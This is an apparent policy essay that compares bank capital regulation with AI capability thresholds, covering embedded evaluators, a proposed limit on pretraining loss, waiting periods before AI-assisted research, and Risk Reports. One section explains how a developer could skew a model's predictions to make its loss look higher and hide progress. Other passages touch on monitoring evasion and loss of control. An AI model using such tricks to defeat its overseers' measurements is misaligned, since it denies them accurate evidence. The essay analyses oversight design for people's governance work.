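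The case for stressed calibration and minimum inputs is plausible, but it rests more on how they work than on measured results. Backtesting is good at exposing understated trading risk after the fact but less good at deterring it. Stress tests helped in 2009, when the government was ready to provide capital, but it is less clear how well an annual test works once banks have had years to prepare for it. The full output floor has only a short record, and the Federal Reserve's published models are still untested.

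Even several remedies together can miss the main threat to a bank. At the end of 2022, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse reported a risk-weighted capital ratio of 14.1% and a leverage ratio of 7.7%, both well above the international minimums. But customers had already begun to withdraw their money after years of scandals and losses, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged an emergency sale to its rival UBS.

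## Which of those remedies could work for capability thresholds?

Because banks' risk estimates were unreliable, regulators checked them with backtests and inspections, and used floors and the leverage ratio to limit what a bank could gain from a low estimate. Most of these remedies have a counterpart in AI. Developers and their critics proposed or started several of these counterparts only in the autumn of 2026, so their designs are easier to judge than their results.

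### Checking old findings against later evidence

A bank that reports a 99% VaR learns by the next evening whether the day's loss exceeded that figure. The equivalent for AI is to compare a developer's conclusions about a model at release with what people later discover about it. No developer appears to do this systematically, but METR came close when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disputed the finding of very low risk on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what had emerged since the release.

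Anthropic's conclusion thus held up better than the argument for it. A backtest only tests whether the conclusion was right, so a developer with a poor method can pass many backtests, especially while most models are harmless.

Catastrophes provide almost no data for backtesting. Suppose a developer believes its models have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, but the true chance is 2%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 98% at the lower rate and 82% at the higher one, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish the two rates. By contrast, a bank whose losses exceeded its VaR ten times too often would have about 25 breaches in a year, and its supervisor could within months stop it from using the model.

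Backtesting therefore needs events that are much more common than catastrophes. Test scores could supply them, since later evaluations can produce higher scores, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview on the simulated network attack. Before a release, a developer could write down, for each of 20 tests, a score it is 90% sure outsiders won't exceed within six months. If the developer is an accurate forecaster, about two of the 20 forecasts should fail. If six failed, the developer would have been either overconfident or very unlucky, since an accurate forecaster would have six or more failures only about 1% of the time. In practice, the scores would rise together when someone found a better way to use the model, so the evidence would be weaker. But a developer with a poor record could still be required to leave a wider margin below its thresholds, much as a bank with many breaches gets a higher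 multiplier.

Incidents are less useful for this purpose. If nobody reports an attack, the model may be unable to help with one, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have noticed the attack.

### Evaluators inside the company

Supervisors of large banks sometimes work inside them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this precedent when he proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Six people from METR started working at Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions.

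Apollo Research makes another argument for access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may also come from a company's own use of a model. These dangers depend on the company's procedures, and no test of the model can show, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers everything the model does.

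OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. Two months later, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms of two of these agreements with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
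|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed areas of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and related records |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |
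| Can it explain how the limits affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats an evaluator's right to explain its limits as essential. This right has already proved useful at Anthropic, because it let readers learn that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another condition on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects readers from office rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that most often exposes a problem.

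Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce concedes that its access is not "employee-like". But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which access requests the company declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

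The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction for capability thresholds, because OpenAI's Critical level applies during development and the thresholds for automated research mainly concern what a model does inside the company. If Transluce discovered a problem with such a model, its present terms would allow it to tell the board's committee but not the public.

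Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even employee-like access falls far short of bank supervision, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant so close to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

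METR's conduct so far is a partial answer. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the research threshold in November, but it could do no more than disagree. The European Central Bank can make a bank hold more capital when it finds that the bank's model is weak, and it has been stricter than the national supervisors who were closer to the banks. For AI, inspection will need evaluators whose income and access don't depend on the company's goodwill, and someone with the power to act on what they find. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, on the limited use of access without skilled evaluators and repeatable tests.

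### Safeguards that don't depend on the test

Bank regulators also set minimum values for some inputs, such as the probability of default. OpenAI already does something similar when it counts a model's refusals on a biology test as correct answers. Developers could likewise assume that a new model is at least as capable as its predecessor unless they can show otherwise. Such assumptions correct only the errors that regulators or developers anticipate.

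Safeguards that a developer keeps regardless of its test results are a closer counterpart to the output floor. Anthropic's promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do, comes close. Its extra protections for models below its higher weapons threshold are a weaker example because it did not promise to keep them.

In the earlier example of ten dangerous models, a threshold raised the total expected harm from 6 to 7.6 because the developer dropped its precautions on the seven models that the tests missed. With the same tests, a floor that required moderate safeguards on every model would have kept the total to 4.8. Even if the tests had caught nothing, the total would have been 6, the same as without a threshold, so with the floor in place, the threshold could not have increased the harm in this example.

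The burden falls on harmless models and their users, and Anthropic relaxed Claude Fable 5's biology filters because of similar burdens. A company will keep a floor only if it can tolerate applying it to models that don't need it, which limits how strong the floor can be.

Someone must also decide which models it covers. California's SB 53 uses computing power, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. Better training methods had made up the difference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had pointed out that such laws assume capability comes mainly from larger training runs, while companies were turning to other methods. Covering every model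 a company offers to the public would avoid the problem but burden many small and harmless ones.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss

The leverage ratio limits a bank with a crude number that is harder to manipulate than a risk estimate. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed also limiting AI development with a crude number.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. Testers take text that the model has never seen, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and calculate

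loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

A lower loss means better prediction. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the right token, and a loss of 0.70 corresponds to 50%.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

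The proposal has an advantage over capability thresholds because a limit on loss would apply even to abilities that nobody has predicted or tested for, just as the leverage ratio applies to risks that a bank's model has missed. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and that possibly nobody is testing for them.

It could also take effect soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall of 0.1 that would have taken four and a half years at the old rate now takes less than eight months. But OpenAI measured this on a fairly small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure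 of Intelligence*, thinks an artefact is unlikely but possible.

### What a loss limit would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. His comparison, as Faisal reports it, combines OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that summarizes many benchmarks:

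| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart with almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's own models show a smaller gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The exact distances depend on Anthropic's index, but few would dispute the order of these models. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, almost three years apart. A loss limit would have restricted very little throughout the rise of reasoning models.

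These comparisons show that a high loss does not prove a model harmless. Limiting loss may still be useful, because reinforcement learning usually achieves more when it starts from a better pretrained model. According to Faisal, Kaplan treats loss as a guide to the least a model can do, not the most.

He also worries that capping pretraining would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the less safe way to gain capability. American banks similarly moved into riskier securities under a stricter leverage rule. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to AI's share of development work and to whether monitoring is improving.

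### Making a model look worse at prediction

A developer could also game the loss itself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it gives a probability of zero to something that sometimes happens. Auditors would catch this at once. A milder version might be harder to spot. Suppose that a model predicts every token with an average loss of 0.70, and its developer then makes it give a probability of one in a million to a token that makes up 1% of the test text. Each appearance of that token now adds a loss of 13.8, so the average becomes

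0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 13.8 = 0.83

At the recent pace, this would conceal about ten months of progress.

Comparing companies is difficult even if nobody cheats, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.90 per token. The one that splits it into 130 tokens has an average of 0.69 and would seem to be inside Pachocki's danger window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of test text.

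They are more concerned about what happens while the limit is in force. Companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large model. If the limit later ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump to nearly where it would have been without the limit. They consider this a weakness but not a reason to reject the idea, because the delay would still have given safety research more time.

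Larsen and colleagues support the proposal on balance, provided a reasonable third party decides what counts as a violation. Pachocki's post doesn't say who would do this. Kaplan would instead combine a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and have embedded evaluators verify all three. His version covers more of the danger, but it brings back the disputes over measurement that using loss was supposed to avoid. Anthropic and METR have already struggled to agree on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

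In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider another simple limit, on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would have an incentive to relabel this work as safety research or product development. Counting everything a company does as capability work would prevent this, but it would also restrict safety research. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition that errs towards counting too much. Bank regulators made a similar compromise with the output floor, which is less crude than the leverage ratio but easier to influence.

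### Waiting instead of measuring

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Under one version, a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research.

Suppose a company needs 100 days to build its next model with the help of its newest one. During a 30-day waiting period, staff use the older model and get half as much done each day. They complete 15 days' worth of work in that time, so the next model takes 115 days, a delay of 15%. If AI became so useful that the next model would take only 20 days, the same waiting period would extend this to 35 days, a delay of 75%.

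The rule becomes stricter as self-improvement speeds up, without anyone having to measure the speed. Countercyclical capital buffers are also supposed to tighten in a boom, but regulators first have to recognize the boom, and many failed to raise the buffers for that reason.

Waiting periods still depend on a few facts from the company. Someone has to decide which models advance the frontier and when training ended. A company that updates a model continuously could claim that no single update qualifies, and it could also classify research as ordinary engineering. But an evaluator inside the company can check dates, records and the use of computers much more easily than whether a model could replace a world-class biologist.

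This remedy slows self-improvement and gives staff time to study a new model, but it does nothing about misuse after release. It also puts a company at the greatest disadvantage if no other company adopts it. In late November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. This shows that at least one company will accept a substantial delay, though Anthropic chose the length itself.

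### Reports without an automatic trigger

Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve wanted to stop using stress tests to set banks' capital automatically, so that banks would have less reason to game the tests. Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. It no longer has to pause when a model crosses a threshold, and it now publishes regular Risk Reports on the dangers from its public models, whether or not they have crossed one.

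The reports give outsiders an argument to examine. When METR reviewed the first report, it criticized the staff survey and found that the report overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. A simple finding of "not crossed" would have hidden that gap. METR then wrote a second review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

But outsiders depend heavily on the company for evidence. METR's updated review (2026) also drew on material that ordinary readers did not have. This material came from earlier work with Anthropic and included passages missing from a public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

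Removing the trigger involves a trade-off. Suppose that under an automatic rule, the pressure on staff is so great that they recognize only 50% of dangerous models, but the company acts on 95% of those it recognizes. It then acts on

0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5%

of all dangerous models. Without the rule, staff might recognize 90%, but if the company acts on only half of these, the result is

0.90 × 0.50 = 45%

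With these numbers, the reports are much more honest and the public is slightly less safe. Separation works only if someone else, such as a regulator, a board or a court, acts on an honest report. Barr's version would also have raised banks' ordinary capital requirements to make up for the lost automatic ones, a safeguard that Anthropic's version lacks. The equivalent in AI would be to pair Risk Reports with stronger safeguards on every model.

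### Looking at the whole sector

After the financial crisis, regulators paid more attention to macroprudential policy, which concerns the financial system as a whole instead of each bank separately. The same approach would address a weakness of marginal risk in AI. Each developer can truthfully report that it adds little risk, but an assessor covering the whole sector would see the total of those additions.

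METR has started to do part of this work. METR (2025) planned to assess the danger of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into public reports on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the AI agents they used internally. METR could state that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

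Participation was voluntary, however, and a total has little effect unless someone can decide which company must reduce its share. Bank regulators can raise a buffer for all banks at once, but no authority has comparable power over AI developers. Also, if METR is the only assessor and uses the same methods at every company, anything it overlooks will go unnoticed at all of them.

AI developers could also be required to hold capital, as banks are, against the harm their models might cause. If the amount depended on a developer's own estimate of the risk, the developer would again have an incentive to underestimate it. For a disaster costing $300 billion, a company that put the annual chance at 0.1% might have to set aside the expected loss of $300 million, and halving its estimate would reduce that amount by $150 million. A flat requirement would remove this incentive, but even $20 billion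 would cover less than 7% of such a loss, and money cannot make up for thousands of deaths. Holding capital could make shareholders more careful and help compensate victims of smaller accidents, but it is a poor substitute for safeguards against the disasters that capability thresholds address.

### From least to most dependent on the developer's tests

The table ranks the remedies by how much they rely on the developer's own measurement, starting with those that rely on it least.

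| Remedy | What the developer still measures or judges | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on every covered model, or flat capital | Nothing about capability | A clear rule on coverage that the developer can't weaken alone |
| Waiting period | When training ended and how staff use the model | Access to internal records |
| Limit on computing power for capability work | How it divides its computing power | A strict definition and an outside judge |
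| Limit on pretraining loss | One score | Shared test text, technical auditors and a separate rule for reinforcement learning |
| Embedded or sector-wide evaluators | Much of the evidence, which evaluators can recheck | Independence, broad access and someone who can act on the findings |
| Backtesting | The original finding, until later evidence arrives | Precise forecasts and frequent results |
| Risk Reports | Most of the evidence and its interpretation | Outside review and someone who will act without a trigger |

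A remedy near the top is not necessarily better. Universal safeguards and waiting periods don't depend on knowing whether a model is dangerous, so they burden harmless models and may be too weak for the most dangerous ones. Deciding when a model needs stronger measures still requires some judgement about its capability, and a threshold is one way to make that judgement.

Combining the two would at least reduce what a developer gains from finding that its model is below the threshold. Suppose that strong safeguards delay a release by six months. If models below the threshold need no safeguards, the finding saves the developer all six months. If every model needs safeguards that take two months, it saves only four. Relying on a convenient finding is also riskier when an evaluator can recheck it.

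The remedies that rely least on the developer's measurements have the greatest need for someone who can enforce them. For now, companies mostly impose these remedies on themselves and can withdraw them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Amodei's outline would put risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits into law. Banks have been subject to such laws for decades, yet they still persuaded governments to delay or soften the rules that left them the least discretion.
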